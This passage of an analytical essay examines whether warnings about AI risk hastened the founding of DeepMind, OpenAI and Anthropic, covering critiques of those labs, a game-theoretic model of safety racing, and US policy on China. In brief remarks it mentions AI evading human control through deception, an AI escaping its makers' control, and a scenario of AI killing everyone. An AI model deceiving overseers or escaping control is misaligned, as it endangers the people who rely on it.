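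Messages from the time therefore confirm the contact, but they do not show that Yudkowsky gave Legg the ambition to build AGI. A 2023 profile in TIME gives another motive. Legg had predicted that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades, and he took the forecast seriously enough to start a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003. He has traced the forecast to a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who was much more optimistic about AGI than Yudkowsky. This account relies on Legg's recollection, though his doctorate is documented.

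Legg also took the danger seriously. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk he gave to about 50 people in London on Halloween 2009, which ended with a slide on what might go wrong with AI by the early 2020s. In 2011, a year after DeepMind was founded, Legg wrote on LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

Before DeepMind existed, Legg had also rejected Yudkowsky's remedy in a comment under one of Yudkowsky's posts. Yudkowsky wanted to solve the problem of Friendliness first and build an AGI afterwards. Legg thought that anyone who tried this without a concrete design for an AGI would probably miss something important. He also expected Friendliness to take longer than the first powerful AGI, so whoever waited for it would probably not be first. Yudkowsky answered that there was no point in building an AGI sooner unless the plan led to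 a good outcome. Unlike Karnofsky's imaginary friend, who acted after taking in only half of the message, Legg had heard all of it and disagreed about what to do.

Yudkowsky's clearest contribution to DeepMind was introducing Legg and Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Thiel had started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the future of AI, in 2006. Legg and Hassabis both spoke there in 2010, when they were looking for money. According to a *Book Review* in the newsletter Millicosm, which retells the story from Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Hassabis then followed Thiel back to his mansion to ask for support, in Torres's version, and Thiel invested $1.85 million.

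The evidence for this link is later recollection. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (*Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*). By then, the events were about fifteen years old. Still, the account fits Altman's post, and nobody involved has an obvious reason to invent it.

Yudkowsky's conference brought Thiel together with two of DeepMind's founders, but Yudkowsky's warnings apparently made little impression on Thiel, who does not seem to have invested out of fear. According to a *Book review* of Mallaby on LessWrong, he liked DeepMind partly because hardly anyone else believed in AGI, and by late 2012 he had stopped investing because the field had become too expensive and, in his opinion, too mainstream. He had also funded Yudkowsky, but in a 2025 lecture he said that this century's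 Antichrist would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, someone like "Greta or Eliezer", as reported in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*.

The warning itself probably influenced Jaan Tallinn's decision to invest in DeepMind. In GiveWell's (2011) published notes of his conversation with Karnofsky, Tallinn said that the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem of Friendly AI to his attention, and that this was its most important contribution. He had also found that AI developers often did not know about the problem. That August he told a physics conference in Copenhagen that AIs superior to humans would wipe people out, as the blog post *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011) reported the next day. He invested in DeepMind the same year. The notes and the blog post establish what Tallinn believed when he invested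 and who had persuaded him. They do not directly show that he invested because of this belief, but that is a fairly safe inference.

### OpenAI

Elon Musk owned a small stake in DeepMind and boasted about it to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, which may be how Google noticed the company. Musk tried to buy DeepMind himself, but Google bought it in 2014. By then he was publicly alarmed about AI. That August he recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

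Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He also recommended Bostrom's book. In a second post, he thanked people who had read his drafts, including Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Luke Muehlhauser, who was still running Yudkowsky's institute. The 2015 posts are better evidence than Altman's 2023 post because he wrote them before OpenAI existed and was not teasing anyone.

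On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought "the answer is almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, and Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. In June Altman sent a fuller plan that made safety a "first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to all of it. They announced OpenAI as a non-profit in December.

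The emails are the best available evidence that a risk argument helped to start an AI company. Altman had accepted the warning that AI could be catastrophic, and he took it as a reason to build AI before Google did. This is an almost pure example of the competition frame. He also knew the caution frame, since he had just recommended a book about it. However, the emails do not mention Yudkowsky, so his influence on the decision has to be traced through Bostrom and Muehlhauser, and through Altman's later statement about it.

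Other accounts of OpenAI's founding give less flattering motives. Hassabis had hoped to gather the best AI researchers into one careful team, and as part of the sale to Google he had negotiated for a committee to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of the committee at SpaceX in 2015. According to Mallaby, Hassabis had invited both men in good faith and was angry that they used what they learned there against him. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2025 that the founders had not trusted Hassabis with so much power, and Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* connected his remarks with emails about an AGI "dictator". But Kokotajlo was not at OpenAI when it began, and co-founder Ilya Sutskever sent the best-known of these emails in September 2017. Sutskever also warned in it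 that Musk might become a dictator, so the email is not clear evidence of what the founders thought in 2015.

Musk gave his own version under oath on 28 April 2026, in the lawsuit he had brought against Altman and OpenAI two years earlier. He told the court, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). A specieist, in Page's sense, favours humans over future digital beings. Musk said the quarrel took place in 2015 and convinced him that Page was not taking the risks seriously.

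That cannot be the whole reason, because Musk had been warning about AI and had tried to buy DeepMind the year before, and in the surviving emails Altman, not Musk, proposed the new laboratory. Musk also stood to gain from saying that he founded OpenAI to protect humanity, because he was seeking more than $150 billion and accusing Altman of betraying that purpose. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had wanted to run the company, left after losing a struggle for control, and now owned a competitor.

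The jury did not decide between them. Goldman's (2026) *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that on 18 May it found Musk had missed the three-year deadline for filing his suit. The nine jurors were unanimous and took less than two hours. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it and dismissed the case, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The dispute then went towards an appeal without a ruling on the core claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Fight Heads to Appeal With Core Claims Untested*. The testimony is still useful to historians, although the verdict adds nothing to it.

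### Anthropic

Dario Amodei had listened to people warn about AI for a decade before he founded Anthropic, and had often disagreed with them. When he, Karnofsky and Jacob Steinhardt met with Yudkowsky's institute in 2013, Karnofsky opened by saying that the three often complained to one another about its bad strategy (transcript in Open Philanthropy, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013). Still, in an interview while he was at OpenAI, Amodei said he could see no reason in principle why an AGI could not destroy humanity, and that people should take this seriously, at least as an unlikely outcome.

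In 2021 he and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. They have since said they wanted to develop AI according to their own view of how to do it safely. They gave this account in retrospect and have a company to promote, but their earlier work on AI safety makes it plausible.

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million, and contributed $25 million himself. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, was another early investor. Most of the $580 million raised in the next round, in 2022, came from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, who had also supported work on AI risk. Torres connects Yudkowsky's blog posts to Tallinn's fear of AI, and Tallinn to Anthropic. Tallinn's statements in 2011 document the first connection, and the company's funding announcement documents the second.

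Anthropic might still have raised money from investors who weren't concerned about existential risk from AI. Its founders had led much of the work on OpenAI's language models, and Amazon later invested $4 billion in the company. But the founders would have had to find such investors in 2021, before ChatGPT showed how much money language models could make, and these investors might have wanted a product sooner.

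### Hoffman's charge and a grant of $30 million

Some of the people who had taken the warnings most seriously were appalled by OpenAI from the start, because it had promised to share its research widely so that no single company would control AI. In *Should AI Be Open?*, published the month OpenAI launched, Scott Alexander (2015) objected that if everyone can have a dangerous technology, the most careless person in the world will be the first to take it. He thought openness made sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, because many people would then have similar systems and nobody could gain too much power by owning the only one. But if an AI could improve quickly from below human ability to far above it, he thought openness would only help careless people build such an AI.

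Ben Hoffman (2017) made the objection more general in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He argued that good people had warned about AI, other good people had given money to help, and the money had made the problem worse. He gave one argument for the case where OpenAI's research led towards superintelligence and another for the case where it did not.

If it did, OpenAI had created a race. DeepMind had been so far ahead that it could have stopped to check its work before doing anything really dangerous. With a close competitor, it might skip safety steps for fear that a less careful team would finish first. OpenAI might see DeepMind hurrying, conclude that it was about to destroy the world, and hurry as well. Both teams could be fairly responsible and still behave like this, since each would trust itself more than the other. OpenAI's published results also helped groups that cared less about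 safety than either team.

Hoffman thought it more likely that the research would not lead towards superintelligence. In that case, in his view, OpenAI did harm by diverting money and attention. Donors would think they had paid for safety, and talented people who wanted to work on the long-term problem would find a famous laboratory that claimed to work on it but did something else. He said he had not met anyone in the field who would argue, as their own opinion, that OpenAI as conceived was a good idea.

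Hoffman was wrong about which case was more likely, but this makes his charge stronger, because OpenAI's work on language models led to ChatGPT and to a race among several companies. He was also partly wrong about openness, since OpenAI became much more secretive and withheld even the size of GPT-4 when it released the model in 2023.

A grant from Karnofsky's foundation prompted him. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) announced $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, and the foundation had proposed this larger arrangement in reply. The foundation said the case for the grant depended more on the partnership than on what the money would buy. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the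 risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage research on alignment.

The foundation had disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis at its launch on distributing AI broadly, because keeping some breakthroughs secret might turn out to be important, and it listed Alexander's essay among its sources. By 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement, but it expected that some might arise later. It also disclosed that two of its advisers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic.

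In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) suspected that OpenAI cared more about the endorsement than the $30 million. By his count, the grant was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. His suspicion is reasonable, given that OpenAI's founders had announced $1 billion in pledges. But if OpenAI did not need the money, withholding it would not have slowed OpenAI much. The grant may still have let OpenAI delay its next search for investors, or helped it recruit people who worried about safety. An assessment would have to weigh these possible effects against whatever Karnofsky achieved on the board, which outsiders know very little about.

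Torres made the broadest charge, that there would probably be no race to build AGI without the people Torres calls doomers. Torres said that Tallinn, Musk, Altman, Amodei and Legg warned of extinction and then funded or founded the companies most likely to cause it, because they assumed that someone would build AGI and thought that it had better be them. In Torres's account, they helped create the danger and then claimed that the only way to avoid it was to put them in charge.

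This complaint is fair when applied to someone who funds a company he believes may kill everyone, but weaker when applied to Yudkowsky, who has not founded an AI company and wants governments to shut such companies down. Torres treats them as one camp, and so counts anything any of them did as an effect of the warnings. The warnings did cause some of it, but Legg's interest in AGI had other sources, and Musk might have wanted to compete with Google even if nobody had told him that AI was dangerous. Torres is more careful in saying that without the Singularity Summit DeepMind might not have got started, "or at least not when it did". The evidence that the summit affected when DeepMind started is much stronger than the evidence that DeepMind would never have started without it.

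### Warnings as advertising

Some critics think that AI companies warn about their products in order to sell them, knowing that investors will take the danger as a sign of power. Unlike an ordinary boast, the warning also makes the company look responsible. Altman came close to saying this in 2015, when he remarked that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Torres quotes the remark about the end of the world as a confession of fear.

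The usual example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could continue a text for several paragraphs, sometimes convincingly. OpenAI said people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse on a large scale, and published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Meanwhile, newspapers had described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, and many researchers had complained that OpenAI was seeking publicity.

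OpenAI's warning brought it publicity. In March 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. But the order of events does not show that the warning was insincere, or that Microsoft invested because of it. Microsoft's engineers could examine the technology themselves. OpenAI had also given a specific reason for its caution and a way to test it, by releasing the model in stages and watching what people did. If the staged release was meant to keep the full model out of circulation, it worked for only about six months, because in August two Brown University graduates published their own copy. A company can believe its warning and also enjoy the attention. Whatever OpenAI's motives, competitors learned that a larger language model was worth building.

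A stronger version of the claim holds that company chiefs made up the danger. Katja Grace (2026) disputed this with a diary in *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*. Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, first tried to contact Yudkowsky about AI risk in 2008. In 2009 she went to stay with people who worried about it, and found about twenty in the southern San Francisco Bay Area. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. When Grace led a survey of AI researchers in 2016, the median respondent already gave a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

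Grace's diary shows that AI companies did not invent the idea of AI risk, but one of her readers asked whether they now use it as advertising and said he could not rule that out. Another pointed out that the heads of the leading companies all talk about the risk at least a little, and said he would expect most of them to dismiss it if such talk only hurt business. He allowed for other explanations. People who expect AI to be enormously important are more likely both to found AI companies and to fear AI, and a company that wants to hire researchers who worry about safety has to sound worried too.

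Warning that AI is dangerous profits a company only up to a point. The warnings may impress investors, but if they also impress voters, the voters may demand a pause, which would cost the company a great deal. The theory that these warnings are advertising therefore predicts that they will be vague or about the distant future, and that companies will resist any rule that would bind them now. It is harder to explain as advertising a chief executive's request for a costly rule that would apply to his own company.

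### If nobody had warned

If Yudkowsky and Bostrom had not written about AI, Legg and Hassabis would probably still have wanted to build AGI, but they might not have met Thiel in 2010. They would soon have found another investor. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto trained AlexNet, a neural network that recognised images far better than earlier programs, and large companies began to compete for people who understood the technique. Hinton was not working to reduce the risk from AI. When Bostrom once asked him why he did the research if he thought that governments would use it to terrorise people, he replied that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". If DeepMind owed its start to the Singularity Summit, the Summit may therefore have brought its founding forward by about two years.

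Without DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the same people would probably have worked for large technology companies, whose AI work did not depend on anyone's fear of extinction. Sutskever left Google to help start OpenAI, and Amodei had worked at Google too. In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind all the leading chatbots, and Google had chatbots running internally before ChatGPT. Facebook had an AI laboratory from 2013 and offered more for DeepMind than Google did.

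Having the parts did not make Google and DeepMind eager to sell a product built from them. DeepMind's leaders looked down on OpenAI's engineering as brute force, and around 2019 they underestimated how much language models would improve just by getting larger, while OpenAI bet on size. According to Mallaby, around 2017 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed little of the founders' interest in the long-term future of AI, and the company was slow to give the public a chatbot. OpenAI then rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby that this was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn.

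Both companies in that rumour owed a good deal to risk arguments. The hurry in late 2022 is the strongest evidence that the warnings sped things up, because Google had the technology and had chosen to wait. Nobody can say how much longer it would have waited. My rough estimate from these dates is that the public race would have started one to four years later without the warnings, which seems more plausible than either no delay or a decade.

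Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer was not convinced, and thought much of Mallaby's own analysis suggested that Altman and Musk set off the race for reasons that seemed to have nothing to do with China. But the alternative Hassabis wanted, a single team of the best researchers, was never very likely, because Facebook already had its own laboratory and able researchers tend to want their own projects.

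How people would have used extra time depends on the safety culture at the leading companies. Defenders of the early warnings think that AI would otherwise have come out of advertising companies or hedge funds whose staff had never considered that it might be dangerous. Some good evidence supports them. Employees of two rival companies, including Christiano, Legg and Amodei, together wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the 2017 paper that showed how to train AI systems on human judgements. Without the warnings, they might not have been working on the problem. At Facebook, by contrast, the chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, regularly dismissed fears of extinction.

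On the other side, good intentions did not last well inside companies. Hassabis's oversight committee came to nothing, and Google eventually absorbed DeepMind completely, as the Millicosm review points out. Google could also have had careful researchers without any new company. Amodei was working there in 2016 when he, Christiano and others wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the first papers to describe the subject in terms that ordinary AI researchers accepted. The warnings probably improved the safety culture of the leading developers, but much of that improvement came from persuading researchers, which did not require anyone to found a competitor.

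### Can a careful developer slow a race?

The founders of these companies usually defend them by arguing that somebody will build powerful AI, so it is better for careful people to be among the leading developers, where they can study the most capable systems, set an example and influence the rules. Their argument could be true even if their companies made AI arrive sooner.

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and did not release it, partly to avoid speeding up the field, as it explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (Anthropic, 2023). This restraint failed because a false rumour that it had ended was enough to make OpenAI hurry. A developer can hold back its own product and still speed up its competitors, because they respond to what they think it will do next.

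Anthropic's example had more effect on written policy. In September 2023 the company published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within about eight months. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, 2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

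The change is sensible in one respect, since if a careful company stops while others carry on, the careless ones take the lead and the world is no safer. But this argument undermines much of the founders' defence. When two companies are level and both follow such a rule, neither will pause, however dangerous their models become. The rule therefore permits restraint mainly when competition is weak. Hoffman had predicted in 2017 that competition would have this effect on a developer that cared about safety.

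Companies in this position need an agreement, and by the summer of 2026 some people inside the industry were asking for one. In July, employees published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the frontier must be paced and pledged that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right" (ANI, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*).

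Altman's pledge is the best evidence so far for the founders' defence. His company quickly matched a promise made by its main rival at the frontier, which it probably would not have done if a charity or a university had made the promise. The essay is also hard to dismiss as advertising, because coordination on pace would cost Anthropic money. But both companies committed to the least demanding of the three proposals. Evaluators can report that a model is dangerous but cannot stop anyone from training the next one, and the proposals that would slow development depend on everybody joining. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns on its own (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

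## How governments responded to warnings about AI

Governments would have to enforce the agreement that some AI companies asked for in September 2026. By then they had been hearing for about a decade that AI would be extremely powerful and might be extremely dangerous. Officials who believe this can try to slow AI down, write rules for it, or make sure their own country gets it first. American officials have mostly done the last two, sometimes under the same president. They left a record of their reasons for some decisions, but for others the main evidence is who advised them.

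### Talk of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) worried that both an actual AI race and talk of one could tempt people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They accepted that the word "race" described something real, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had just announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

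The 2023 *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* partly blamed people who warn about AI for competition between countries, arguing that the spectre of an all-powerful machine makes governments compete to build and control it. It also argued that this fear benefits technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

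But companies could talk about a race with China even if nobody feared extinction. According to Transformer's May 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Mark Zuckerberg told a 2018 Senate hearing on a Facebook data scandal that rules on technologies such as facial recognition could make American firms fall behind Chinese ones. In 2017, Altman had told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

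Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued that China is not racing to AGI. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was near, and that China's leaders had not made it a national target. The government mainly wanted businesses to adopt AI, so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a huge state project. In their view, the race to AGI was among American companies, which brought up China when they wanted to avoid rules.

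Transformer gave further evidence in an article that draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. China's main AI plan does not mention AGI, and the government has not tried to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state project would require. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Most of this evidence comes from public documents, and a government that wanted AGI for its armed forces might keep that secret. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build AGI, and China's five-year plan of March 2026 includes a cautious line about exploring ways to do so. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke therefore make a good case about the Chinese state's priorities up to 2025, but a weaker one about Chinese companies or what the state will do next.

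If they are right, American officials who hurry to beat China are competing with a programme that does not exist, and they may persuade China to start one. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race a "dangerous fiction" that could be self-fulfilling, like the war that Merton's two nations caused by expecting it. One anecdote suggests how this could happen. The policy researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House announced that America was racing for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant there said the announcement made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

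### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) used a short mathematical model to show how people who fear a disaster can still cause one by racing one another.

Suppose *n* teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

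A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When µ is 1, the least capable team can only just match the most capable one if it drops every precaution and the other drops none. When µ is large, skimping gains a team very little.

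In an example with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams both choose a safety level of 0.8, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.008. It also loses 0.005, because the cut makes a disaster slightly more likely in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway. Both teams therefore keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and loss are equal and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

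Armstrong and colleagues worked out the chance of disaster for any number of teams, under three assumptions about what the teams know.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster | When µ is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(*en*), if µ < *en* | 0 |
| Only its own | 1 − µ*n*/((*n*+1)(*en*−*e*+1)), if µ < *en*−*e*+1 | (*en*−*e*+1)ⁿ/((*n*+1)µⁿ) |
| Everybody's | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n*+1)), if µ < *e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n*+1)) + (µ−*e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n*+1)µⁿ) |

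With µ fixed at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Know nothing | Know own capability | Know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity raises the risk in every column, because teams mind losing more. Adding teams usually raises it too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, for instance, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

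More surprisingly, information makes things worse. Suppose everyone knows that the leader's capability is 0.9 and its rival's is 0.7. When enmity is 1, the rival will drop all its precautions if that lets it win. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. When enmity is 0.5, the leader can keep its safety at 0.4. The rival could still overtake it, but only with an AI so unsafe that the rival would do just as well to let the leader win. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a close race between enemies is very dangerous.

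The teams would do better if they could bind themselves to be careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model in terms of each team's expected payoff. When two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 1 know everybody's capabilities, this payoff is one sixth, compared with one half if both took full precautions. Each team would still have an incentive to cheat, so a promise to take precautions would have to be enforceable.

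### What a warning changes in the model

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that every team already understands the danger. If some teams do not, whether a warning raises or lowers the risk depends on what they believed before they heard it. A team that thought a disaster impossible would take no precautions, because in the model precautions would only slow it down. If two such teams race, disaster is certain. Suppose that enmity is 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A warning that persuades both teams then reduces the risk to 50 per cent. If it also attracts three more teams, the risk is 80 per cent, which is still lower than without the warning. But if the first two teams already understood the danger, the warning only attracts competitors, and the risk rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

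A warning can also change enmity, *e*, which compares the loss from a rival's victory with the loss from a disaster. Someone who learns that misaligned AI could kill everyone, including its makers, should mind a rival's safe victory less by comparison, so *e* falls. But *e* rises if the warning is that whoever builds AGI first will rule the world, because that gives people more reason to fear a rival's victory. For two teams that don't know their own or each other's capability, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk of disaster from zero to 50 per cent. This supports Karnofsky's advice to tell people first that the danger is shared.

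Warnings often include news of a rival's progress, which increases the risk in the model. But secrecy has drawbacks that the model does not include. Armstrong and colleagues noted that it can make agreements harder to reach, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that it makes a proper public debate about the dangers harder.

The model also leaves out timing. Each team chooses its level of safety once, so a warning that makes the whole race happen three years earlier doesn't change the result. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, explains why timing should matter. Safety research needs time with AI systems at each level of ability, so when developers hurry from one level to the next, researchers have learned less by the time the dangerous systems arrive.

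*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a newer model in which two firms choose at every moment how fast to go, from a complete pause to full speed. The danger depends on how far the leading firm has advanced beyond what safety research can handle. The greater the hazard, the easier it is for the firms to hold each other to a slower pace. At intermediate levels of hazard, both racing and slowing down are equilibria, so each firm does what it expects the other to do. A warning that convinces both firms of the danger could therefore slow them down, while one that convinces each firm that the other will race could speed them up. Neither model includes voters, lobbyists or a government that might be mistaken about its rival.

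### Warnings that reached Washington

Warnings about AI clearly influenced President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government. The order's list of dangerous abilities included evading human control through deception, an idea that came from people who worried about misaligned AI.

The same administration tried to keep China from getting advanced AI. In October 2022 it restricted exports of the chips needed to train large AI models, publicly citing China's human rights abuses and its military. Some officials who prepared the controls had other concerns as well. According to Transformer, they included Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Several think tanks that advised the administration took money from Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's foundation, which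 has since been renamed and is also Transformer's main funder. After ChatGPT came out, senior officials increasingly believed that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whichever country got it first would stay ahead.

So people who feared AI helped to shape a policy of staying ahead of China. In the model, a larger lead lets the leader be more careful, so their influence does not in itself make the policy a backfire, even if it worked as they intended. But the controls also showed the Chinese government how important America thought these chips were, and gave it a reason to develop its own.

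Leopold Aschenbrenner's long essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, combined the caution and competition frames. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and would soon lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He thought superintelligence would give its owner "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage" (quoted in Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*). He devoted one chapter to the risk of losing control of it, and argued that America should use part of a healthy lead over China to deal with that risk. He also wanted the country to spend a trillion dollars on computing and electricity, and expected the government to take charge of the work.

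Aschenbrenner understood the danger and still recommended a race. The safety of his plan depends on the leader slowing down at the right moment. An official could easily accept the part about the trillion dollars and postpone the slowdown. Soon after making the recommendation, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that mainly buys shares in chip, energy and data-centre companies. It is now said to manage more than $1.5 billion.

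That November, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made AGI its first recommendation of the year. It asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. It also asked for long contracts with AI companies and priority in the supply of materials, but it set no conditions about safety. Its definition of AGI, as a system better than the best human minds at every task, is much like the one used by people who fear AI. The commissioners might have got this idea from the companies or from Aschenbrenner, but the text doesn't show which. The recommendation does show that by 2024 the claim that AGI would be enormously powerful had reached an official body without the claim that it might be uncontrollable.

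Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, replied a month later that the reasons for such a race are also reasons against it. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, and countries put their survival first, a rival about to lose has a strong reason to attack while it still can. A system powerful enough to defeat another country's army might also be powerful enough to escape its makers' control, and it would give whoever controlled it a great deal of power over their own democracy. This is a good argument against anyone who wants the race because of what superintelligence could do, but it is weaker against officials who expect AI to be an ordinary, though valuable, technology.

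The second Trump administration included both kinds of official. The president revoked Biden's executive order on his first day, in January 2025. In an interview that May, the journalist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance about pausing AI. Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others wrote partly to show where a race with China could lead. In the scenario, the race can end with AI killing everyone. Vance said he did not know whether America could pause, because if China carried on, Americans might "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", as Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes him. He did not dismiss the warning, but he judged it in terms of competition with China.

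Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, made a similar choice more firmly when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" is the safety researchers' term for the problem, so Hegseth or someone on his staff knew the argument and rejected it.

Other officials supported racing without believing that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction that had been proven wrong. David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy there, wanted the rest of the world to run on American chips and software. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 largely follows their view. It begins by claiming that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and calls for fewer rules, faster construction of data centres and more AI in government.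 It also provides for research on controlling AI systems and tests of whether they could help someone make biological weapons. The risk arguments probably explain these passages, but not the plan's main aim, which several of its supporters justified on commercial grounds.

### The campaigns against AI rules

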